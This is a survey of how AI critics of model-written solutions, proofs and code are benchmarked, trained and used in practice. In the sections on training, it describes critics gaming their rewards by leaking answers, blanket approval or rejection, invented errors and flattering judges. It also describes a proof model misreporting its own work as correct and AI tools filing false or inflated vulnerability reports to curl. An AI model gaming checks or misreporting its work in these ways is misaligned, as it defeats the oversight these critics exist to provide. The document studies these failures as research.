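Favouritism by the Claude grader probably doesn't explain the main results in FindTheFlaws. OpenAI's o3-mini came first on several datasets. In law, where the Claude models led by a wide margin, most of the gap appeared in the verdicts, which don't need a grader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 81% of the flawed sentences and GPT-4o caught 56%, and the grader accepted nearly all of both models' explanations for the sentences they caught.

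The grader's instructions may matter more than any bias it has toward particular critics. It accepts a critique only if the critique explicitly mentions the same errors as the expert's note, so a critic gets no credit for reporting a different but real flaw.

### Finding the first wrong step

Scoring a critic only on where it locates an error avoids the need for a grader. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions that 12 open-weight models wrote for mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. A critic has to give the number of the first wrong step or say that there is none. Later steps don't count, because it is hard to say whether a step is wrong if it follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

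The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts and the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the step with the error. A critic that accepts every solution scores zero because it identifies no errors.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a right answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step when the problems were school-level, compared with 51.8% in the hardest of the test set's four parts.

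Some researchers no longer use ProcessBench. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) leave it out of *Reasoning Jury* because its solutions are much shorter than those in newer tests. Others still use it to test small models and models that score individual steps, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) and *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026).

### Errors in hard proofs

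*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on errors that leading models make on olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, mostly to open-ended problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours judging all 1,860 steps. In the test's three versions, a critic judges every step, judges the whole solution, or names the first wrong step. The table uses the same kind of combined score as ProcessBench.

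| Critic | Every step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

All five critics did worst at naming the first wrong step. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58.0 on the same task in ProcessBench. Its results here imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues report that weak critics generally pass almost every step. Some models did better when they had to judge every step and the researchers worked out the first error from those judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 this way.

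Hard2Verify has critics judge every step and counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, so a critic can get credit for several steps after finding a single flaw.

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published newer results for judging every step. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5 a year earlier. The test still separates most models, but scores at the top have stopped rising. Most of the steps Claude Opus 4.6 flagged were indeed wrong, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

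*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also scores explanations. Experts marked 888 model-written proofs for university and doctoral exam problems, and separated *fatal* errors, which break the argument, from *recoverable* ones, which a small correction can fix.

One of these proofs tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any curve enclosing a given area. Its sixth step confuses two sign conventions, which is easy to repair. Its last step contains a fatal error. It shows that any shortest curve must be a circle and concludes that the circle is the shortest, without proving that a shortest curve exists. A critic that rejected the proof only because of the sign error would identify a real flaw and reach the right verdict but miss the reason the proof fails. A test that rewards finding the first error would give this critic full marks.

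The table compares scores for the verdict alone with scores that also take the location and explanation into account.

| Critic | Verdict alone | With location and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The drop from one column to the next understates the problem, because a critic that rejects an invalid proof for the wrong reason still gets half credit. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs and scored 55.1 on them. It would have scored almost 37 even if it had named the wrong flaw every time.

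The critics also made opposite mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but caught only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as an error. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a checking model gave inconsistent verdicts, so these scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary proofs.

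Tests that ask models to judge short pieces of code are much closer to saturation. In Mahmud's November 2026 test of hardware designs, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the right verdict 97.4% of the time. Mahmud set aside 22 difficult pairs, each with one correct and one faulty design, for future models. The best reviewer judged both designs correctly in 77% of these pairs.

### Judging a critique by the repair

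*RealCritic* (2025) counts a critique as good if it leads to a correct solution, so it needs no record of the error. Its eight tasks, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions, all have known answers, so a program can score the correction. It tests how well models critique their own solutions and other models' solutions, and how well they do over several rounds.

Scoring a critique by whether the revised answer is correct measures something users care about, but it can misjudge the critique. A bad critique can get credit because a capable model may ignore the false complaint and solve the problem from scratch. A good critique may get no credit if a weaker model fails to use it.

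Wang and colleagues had a model retry 877 solutions to competition problems in which their system had reported errors. When the model saw only the locations of the reported errors, 71.2% of its new answers were right. When it also saw what was wrong and how serious it was, 76.2% were right, a smaller improvement than one might expect.

*CriticEval* (2024) separately tests how well models criticize an answer, compare two answers, correct an answer, and judge other critiques. GPT-4 had the highest overall score of seven commercial models, 72.6 against 69.3 for the next. These models are so old that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

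### Errors that the test sets leave out

A record of errors contains only what its makers noticed. The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level expertise and could see reference solutions, but they found no error in a few solutions whose final answers were wrong. Zheng and colleagues removed these solutions, which were fewer than 1% of the total. An open-ended proof has no final answer that could reveal such an oversight. A record can also list an error where there is none. In Mahmud's test, all 12 models failed on only one design, because its specification did not match its reference design.

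Test makers also remove cases that experts dispute. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because too few annotators agreed, and Recchia and colleagues excluded about a fifth of the sentences on surgery because only one of two experts objected. The errors that remain are mostly ones that experts recognise and agree on. The same rule would probably remove much more from a collection of philosophical arguments, where experts often disagree about whether an objection succeeds.

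Some errors have no single location. A proof may establish only one direction of an "if and only if" claim, with every step correct, or answer a slightly different question from the one asked. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has critics label such errors "whole solution" and state what the question asks for alongside what the solution delivers. Even errors planted in a particular step can be hard to locate. For the science questions in FindTheFlaws, a model given both solutions still disagreed with the experts about where the first error occurred in a quarter of cases.

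Those science questions are also the part of FindTheFlaws most like work written to hide its flaws, because experts revised the errors to deceive. But the experts were trying to fool non-experts, and the medical and programming sets favour mistakes that an early version of GPT-4 made or missed. Recchia and colleagues caution that models trained to deceive may make different kinds of errors, and suggest using such training to produce harder examples. A high score on the existing sets is therefore weak evidence that a critic would catch a capable model trying to pass off a bad argument as sound.

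## Experiments that train critics on checkable outcomes

Known answers and test results can be used to train critics as well as to test them. Training requires a score for every critique, and McAleese and colleagues got their scores by paying contractors to rank critiques. Since 2025, researchers have mostly looked for cheaper scores based on outcomes they can check with a program or an answer key, such as whether the critic's verdict is right or whether a repaired program passes its tests. These outcomes are only weakly related to whether the critique is true, so a critic can often score well without finding the flaw.

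### Imitating a stronger model's critiques

The simplest method has no reward and just trains a model to copy good critiques. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers, most of them in mathematics, and had GPT-4o criticize each answer. GPT-4o accepted about 56% of them. For a question x, an answer y and a critique c, training adjusts the model to maximize

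log P(c | x, y)

which is the log-probability that the model gives to GPT-4o's critique. In the paper's example, an answer credits mitosis, or ordinary cell division, with producing eggs and sperm. GPT-4o objects that a different process, meiosis, produces them, and the model learns to write that objection when it sees that answer.

The researchers then tested how well the trained model solved problems. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

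| Training | Average on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Imitating the unreliable answers | 35.1 |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4o had accepted | 40.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1 |

Little of the gain comes from critiques being longer than answers, since training on critiques about as long as ordinary answers still gave a score of 55.2. Training took 8 GPU-hours, not counting the computation GPT-4o used to write the critiques. SimpleRL, a rival method that used reinforcement learning, took 1,152. The two methods had nearly the same average on five tests (50.2 and 50.9).

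All of these scores measure how well the model solves problems. Wang, Yue and Chen did not test whether the trained model found more flaws. Criticizing its own answers did not improve its score. With the same amount of randomness, it solved 78.8% of the problems in the MATH test by answering directly, and 77.9% when it criticized each answer and started again if it found an error. In one case, it correctly worked out that four bowls and four glasses make 16 pairings, confirmed the calculation, and then rejected the answer.

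No outside check verifies that these critiques are accurate. The researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found that about 20% were inaccurate. In one of them, GPT-4o marked a wrong solution to 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 = 0 as correct. Multiplying by 5 gives 43x² + 25x + 28 = 0, whose roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86, but the solution has −5 where it should have −25. The paper's correction is also wrong, because it repeats an arithmetic error from the solution and gives 5√213 instead of √4191. The method therefore depends on the quality of the teacher. With the weaker GPT-4o mini as teacher, the average fell from 57.1 to 52.0.

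Wang, Song and colleagues use an answer key instead of a teacher. Each model criticizes its own solutions, and a critique goes into the training data only if it is correct according to the key. This training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 55.6% to 60.2%. Training on the model's own correct solutions gave 57.9%. In a second stage, GPT-4o scored the model's reflections for qualities such as truthfulness and precision, and reinforcement learning on these scores raised accuracy to 63.1%.

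Checking against the answer key can remove critiques with a wrong verdict, but not those that reach the right verdict for a false reason. Without the key, the model would be learning from its own unchecked critiques. The researchers also report that a larger share of reflections became "effective", but they count every reflection in a correct solution as effective. That share tends to rise whenever accuracy does, so it is weak evidence of better critique.

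### Rewarding a critique for the repair

Another approach is to reward a critique when it leads to a correct repair, much as *RealCritic* scores critiques. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to programming problems in a method called CTRL. A generator writes a program, the critic critiques it, and the generator revises it. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all its unit tests and 0 otherwise. Training updates the critic but not the generator.

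The critic first imitates critiques that a model wrote with the help of test results, such as an input on which the program failed. The researchers leave these hints out of the training examples, so the critic has to learn to write such critiques without running the code. Reinforcement learning follows, on 18,820 problems. The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, and each leads to one revision. If R is a critique's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, the critique's *advantage* is

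A = (R − μ) / σ

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight revisions pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the two successful critiques get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. If all eight revisions pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

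The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. All figures are percentages of all programs.

| Critic | Passed after revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Untrained, but shown the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
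| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

The trained critic, CTRL, was given no test results here, but it helped as much as an untrained critic that had them. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24% of programs passed, which gives the paper's headline figure of a 106% improvement. CTRL also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model, whose pass rate on the same problems rose from 20.61% to 25.45% over five rounds. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, a single critique from CTRL helped GPT-4o less than one from the untrained critic.

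In CTRL, unit tests check the revised program, not the critique, so a critic can earn the reward by leaking the answer. If it writes out a correct program, or describes the right algorithm in enough detail, the generator can copy it and pass the tests, even if the critique is wrong about the old program. Vague advice can also work, since a capable generator may find a bug by itself when told only to "check the edge cases". Subtracting the group's mean reward keeps a vague critique from being reinforced when every critique in the group succeeds. But if vague critiques succeed as often as precise ones, training does not favor the precise ones.

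CTRL's instructions tell the critic not to provide direct solutions, but two of the three sample critiques in the paper come close to doing so. One concerns a program that should count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program adds the two counts, so it counts a substring twice if it meets both conditions. For the string "0" and k = 1, it returns 2 instead of 1. The critique mentions this overlap but also includes the false claim that the program misses some substrings. It then recommends checking all substrings with nested loops. A generator that follows this advice can write a correct program without identifying what was wrong with the old one, and the critic isn't penalized for the false claim. The other critique describes a program's mishandling of a circular arrangement in general terms, then sets out a different algorithm step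 by step.

Two measurements fit this pattern. Programs revised with CTRL's critiques resembled the originals less than those revised with ordinary self-critiques, with an average similarity of 0.31 against 0.48. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL's critiques timed out, compared with 10.5% of first attempts. Xie and colleagues interpret the lower similarity as a sign that the critic recommends structural changes, which a bad program may well need, but the figures would be much the same if the critic simply supplied new solutions.

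Researchers have tried several ways to prevent leaks. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) masks passages of feedback that reveal the right answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to reword questions, not to criticize answers, and penalizes it when the rewording makes the right answer much easier for another model to predict. If applied to critics, this penalty could also penalize good critiques, because they make the right answer easier to predict too. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if it leads to a correct answer and passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. The paper adds the second check because critiques that are vague, or that did not cause the improvement, can pass the first.

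When a task has no unit tests or answer key, a judge model can decide whether a revision is better than the original answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach on tasks that include dialogue, summaries, mathematics and code. A generator writes five revisions for each critique, and the judge compares each one with the original answer twice, with the order swapped. The critic's reward is the share of these ten comparisons that the revisions win, counting a tie as half a win.

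With GPT-4 as the judge in the final test, a small Llama 2 critic's score on this measure rose from 70.8% to 81.1%. When Yu and colleagues instead trained the critic on the judge's preferences between critiques, it reached only 72.3%. Comparing the answers that critiques lead to therefore seems to give a better training signal than comparing the critiques directly. The trained critics also led to more correct answers on tests with answer keys, so they had learned more than how to score well with a judge. But during training, the judge's preference is the only check on whether a critique is right. If the judge favours longer or friendlier answers, training can reward the critic for asking for them.

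### Rewarding the verdict as well

A critic trained only on repairs may remain poor at deciding whether an answer needs repair. CTRL's reinforcement learning raised the average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of its verdicts only from 68.6 to 69.1. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains this by studying critics trained on school mathematics with several versions of the repair reward.

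Giving critics a reward of 1 whenever the revised answer was right made them too conservative. They protected right answers but led to few repairs. Subtracting the original answer's score from the reward gave similar results, as one would expect, since a critique can't change the original answer. Critics given a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one led to more repairs but also put more right answers at risk.

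Suppose 70% of a generator's answers are right, but the critic can't tell which. If the critic recommends changing every answer, the generator keeps 80% of the right answers right and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 65%. If the critic recommends no changes, accuracy stays at 70%.

| Average reward | Recommend no change | Recommend a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any right revised answer | 0.70 | 0.65 |
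| 1 for a repair, 0.2 for keeping a right answer | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The critic does best by approving everything under the plain reward and by objecting to everything under the weighted one. Either habit earns a decent reward without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Critique-RL trains that skill first. In stage one, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key. In stage two, training maximizes

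r_refine + 0.2 r_dis − β KL

where r_refine is 1 if the revised answer is right, r_dis is 1 if the verdict on the original answer is right, and KL measures how far the critic has drifted from its state at the end of stage one. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

The table shows what percentage of revised answers and verdicts were correct on MATH for Qwen2.5-3B, which solved 36.9% of the problems without a critic.

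| Training of the critic | Right after revision | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 |
| Stage one only | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Stage two only | 47.6 | 79.7 |
| Both stages, but no verdict reward or KL penalty in stage two | 47.3 | 77.7 |
| Both stages in full | 48.6 | 82.8 |

Stage one alone improves verdicts but does not reward the critic for useful advice. Stage two alone comes within one point of the full method, which suggests that most of the gain comes from rewarding the verdict and the repair together, not from the order of training. A second pass through both stages raises the scores to 51.0 and 86.5.

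Critique-RL needs the answer key for both rewards. Without it, only the critic trained by imitation would remain, and Xi and colleagues used correct answers to select the critiques for that training too. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards correct verdicts and successful repairs. According to the paper, its critics can identify the wrong step in ProcessBench solutions, though they were trained without labels for individual steps.

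Rewarding critics for correct verdicts gives them new ways to score well without finding flaws. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that even random guesses are right half the time, so many critiques with false reasoning earn full reward. To separate good critiques from lucky ones, its method samples several revisions for each critique and counts how many are right. If 80% of the training solutions are wrong, a critic can also earn 80% of the possible reward by rejecting all of them. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a critic trained on unbalanced data began to reject nearly everything, and the problem went away when the researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

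*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* studied models that criticize two responses and choose the better one. When leading models chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed roughly 20% to 30% of the time. Some made false claims, while others raised minor points and missed the main problem. The paper therefore also rewards models for making the same main points as a person who criticized the same responses.

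On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a critique was sound with 92% accuracy when it could compare the critique's main points with those of the human critique, and with 73% accuracy when it couldn't. For GPT-5 mini, accuracy fell from 86% to 49%, which is about chance. Models tended to exploit the reward when it measured only recall, so the researchers used a score that combines recall with precision.

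A critic that can reach the right verdict may still have trouble defending it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic rewarded for right verdicts learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince a judge model of the right verdict. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between detecting flaws and explaining them.

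### Checking the flaws that a critic names

Proofs are harder to use for training because they often have no final answer that a program can check against an answer key. In the usual setup, described in *ProofVerifier* (2026), a critic writes a long analysis of a proof but is rewarded only for a correct final verdict of valid or invalid, so nearly all of what it writes goes unscored.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with a similar reward and then fixed its main weakness. They had a model write proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503, and mathematicians gave a sample of the proofs a score s. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. The critic, which they call a verifier, lists the problems it finds and gives its own score s′. Its reward for the score is

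R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward does not depend on the list of problems. If a proof deserves 0 because its fourth step is false, a critic can give it 0 for an invented error in the second step and still earn full reward.

*Meta-verification* is a separate check of whether the problems in a critique exist and justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of critiques on this, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict their ratings. The critic's reward then became

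R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the critique follows the required format, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, the critic with the invented error now earns 0 if the meta-verifier rates its analysis 0, even though its score for the proof is exactly right.

The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the critic's scores stayed the same. The new reward therefore seems to have improved the critic's reasons without improving its verdicts. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it. New ratings from mathematicians would be much better evidence that the critic invents fewer errors.

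The researchers next used the critic to train a model that writes proofs. When they asked this model to assess its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both the proof and an honest assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Y is the critic's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, the product of its own R_score and R_meta. When R_Y is 0, a self-assessment that rates the proof 0 and correctly describes its errors brings the total reward to 0.24, while one that rates the proof as perfect leaves it at 0. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

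The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores reflect skill at writing proofs, skill at criticizing them and a great deal of computation, so it's impossible to tell from them how much meta-verification contributed. More direct evidence of the model's skill at criticism is that its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that it typically identified the real flaws in the proofs it could not complete.

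Mathematicians' scores for proofs and critiques are the outside check in this method. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues stopped collecting new scores and let the models label new proofs. The critic analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof counts as correct. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof becomes an example of a correct one, and the next version of the critic learns to accept it. Running many more analyses would not help if the models all miss the same kind of error.

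Kong and colleagues used meta-verification to train their own critic in 2026. Their meta-verifier compares each critique with the experts' account of the proof, which should make it harder for a false but plausible complaint to earn a reward. They also run the trained critic eight times and accept a proof only if all eight runs accept it. This system scored 82.1 on a held-out set of proofs, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest effort. Requiring eight approvals risks rejecting valid proofs, as Dong found with repeated code reviews. If a single run wrongly rejects 3% of valid proofs, and the runs err independently, the eight runs together reject about 22%.

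*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the idea to images. When its critic rejects an image, a separate model checks whether the critic's explanation identifies a real problem. If that model has no expert account of the flaws to compare with, whether the explanation counts as correct depends on the model's own judgment.

### Labels from a formal proof checker

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the experts with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes each step of a proof in both English and Lean's language. It gets no feedback from Lean, so its errors come from real attempts to prove the theorem. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The English steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the failed step and all later ones are labelled incorrect. A formal step can fail because of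 its syntax even when the mathematics is sound, so a second model judges which kind of failure occurred, and the researchers discard proofs that fail only for formal reasons. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without any human labelling.

The critic sees only the English. It labels each step and gives an overall verdict, and its reward is

r = 0.7 R_step + 0.3 V

where V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof with both correct and incorrect steps, R_step is the share of correct steps that it labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. A critic that gives every step the same label therefore earns nothing for the steps. Suppose the last two steps of a six-step proof are incorrect and the critic flags only the last. R_step is 1 × 0.5, and the total reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65.

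The table compares Qwen3-4B, a small model, before training, after training on PRM800K (an older collection of about 800,000 human labels of solution steps), and after the same amount of training on Lean's labels. Each test has its own scoring method, with a maximum of 100.

| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Lean's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (200 held-out proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
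| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad-level proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

On LeanPRM-Bench, the trained model did about as well as four leading commercial models, which had no special training for the task and scored between 71.7 and 80.3. But Lean labelled both the training data and the test, so part of the gain may come from learning what Lean accepts. The gain on Hard2Verify is better evidence of skill at checking proofs because experts labelled its solutions, though the commercial models were still well ahead, with scores of 81 to 86. Training on Lean's labels hardly helped on ProcessBench, perhaps because Lean is stricter about missing justification. Lean rejects a step that is true but poorly justified, while ProcessBench counts the gap as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

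Lean checks the formal version of a step exactly, but it doesn't check the English sentence beside it. When Claude Opus 5 examined 47 of the proofs labelled incorrect without seeing the labels, it found no error in 20. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the kinds of failure that were usually formal rather than mathematical. Even among the two most common kinds of mathematical error they kept, Claude judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. They attribute this mostly to correct steps whose formal version failed and which the second model then misclassified. Without Lean, the labels would depend entirely on the judgment of models like these. The reward depends only on the labels and the critic's verdict, so a critic that flags the right step for a false reason still gets full reward.

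## Records of critics in everyday use

Outside experiments, software companies run critics on proposed code changes, security researchers use them to search widely used programs for flaws, and scientists use them on papers they are about to submit. The flaws in this material occur naturally, but nobody has a list of them to score the critics against. Operators mostly track how people respond to the comments, such as whether a programmer changed the code.

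### Code review at OpenAI and Anthropic

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that an automatic reviewer checks every proposed change to OpenAI's own code. By October 2025, it was also checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole codebase and run programs. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

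Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but the share of comments that were correct could be higher or lower. Some of the comments that led to no change were probably false, but others may have been right about something too small to fix. Programmers may also have acted on some wrong comments, because making a harmless edit can be quicker than arguing, especially when a coding agent makes the edit.

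Trębacz and colleagues also use this measure to check for a blind spot. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it might overlook the kinds of mistakes that Codex makes. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes by people. They take this as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code. But the figures cover only the comments it made, so even if it missed half of Codex's bugs, people could still act on its remaining comments just as often.

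In another, more direct test, they gave the reviewer code with known problems and varied how much computation it could use. With less computation, it found a smaller share of the problems, and that share fell faster on code written by models than on code written by people. Even this test covers only problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and a person had confirmed.

Anthropic runs a similar service. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents search a change for bugs in parallel, try to filter out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review averages about 20 minutes. Within the company, the service reported issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that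 the share of changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic adopted the service.

The 1% figure is a lower limit on false alarms, because an engineer who disagrees with a comment can ignore it without marking it wrong. The rise to 54% shows that reviews contain more comments, which would happen with any reviewer that comments a lot.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision, partly because even a correct comment can be more trouble than it is worth, such as one about a typo in a private research notebook. Users also notice false alarms at once but may never learn of a missed bug, so their complaints give operators another reason to favour precision and make the reviewer comment less.

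An automated reviewer that makes few comments is safe only if people keep looking for bugs themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They also report that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix. This is some evidence that fewer bugs get through, but they had no comparison group, and better coding models could also explain the drop.

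### False reports and real ones at curl

The best public account of AI-written bug reports comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) explains how curl's maintainers handle reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Stenberg, who leads the project, was then one of seven people on its security team. Several of them usually assess each report, which takes from hours to several days, so a false report generated in minutes can use up days of skilled work.

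During 2025, people sent curl a growing number of reports that sounded plausible but described problems that did not exist. curl paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, so even careless reporters had some chance of being paid. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes Stenberg's attempts to stop these reports. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In January 2026, curl ended its reward program.

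Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April false submissions to curl were no longer a problem, although nearly every report now involved AI and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The curl project was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. The end of the rewards may have driven away careless reporters, but people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better tools probably contributed too.

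Two batches of findings from Anthropic's systems show how much the results depend on what counts as a correct report. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan in May with Anthropic's model Mythos. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) covers a batch that arrived in November from a service Anthropic runs for open-source projects.

| Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
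|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from Mythos, May 2026 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 45 from OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The precision of the November batch is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 91% if any real problem counts. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for the lowest level of severity. In this batch, 80% of reports described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, compared with about 43% of ordinary reports to curl earlier in 2026.

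One of the 45 reports was completely wrong. It recommended replacing correct code in curl with code that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Accurate reports also take time to handle. Stenberg complains that they are much too long, that most of the suggested repairs need further human work, and that many of the bugs are ones no user has run into. According to Stenberg, curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could recover. In October the project began handling the less serious reports in public, partly in the hope that outsiders would help assess them.

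### What a working test case settles

Many reports now come with a *reproducer*, a short program or input that makes the reported fault happen. If the maintainer runs it on a copy of the software and the fault appears, they don't have to trust the report's reasoning or its sender. Writing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but Stenberg says it now takes only "a prompt or two". Every finding in the November batch included a reproducer.

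A reproducer shows what a program does, but someone still has to decide whether the program should do that. Calling `n_lists(-1)` returns an empty list on any machine, but this is a bug only if the function is supposed to reject negative numbers. Three of the five findings from Mythos failed for a similar reason, as they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The scan's report had called all five "confirmed" after the system reread the source code, but the code could not show what curl's developers had promised users.

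A reproducer also does not show that a fault matters. Stenberg describes reports in which a model combines options in a sequence that nobody is likely to use. The fault appears just as reliably, but the maintainers must judge whether it could harm anyone. If a reproducer fails, the report may still be right, because some faults appear only on certain systems or with certain settings.

### Larger searches for vulnerabilities

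Other projects received far more findings in 2026. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports results from companies that used Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its staff considered the false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

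Anthropic publishes running totals of the possible vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers, with a warning that they might include false positives.

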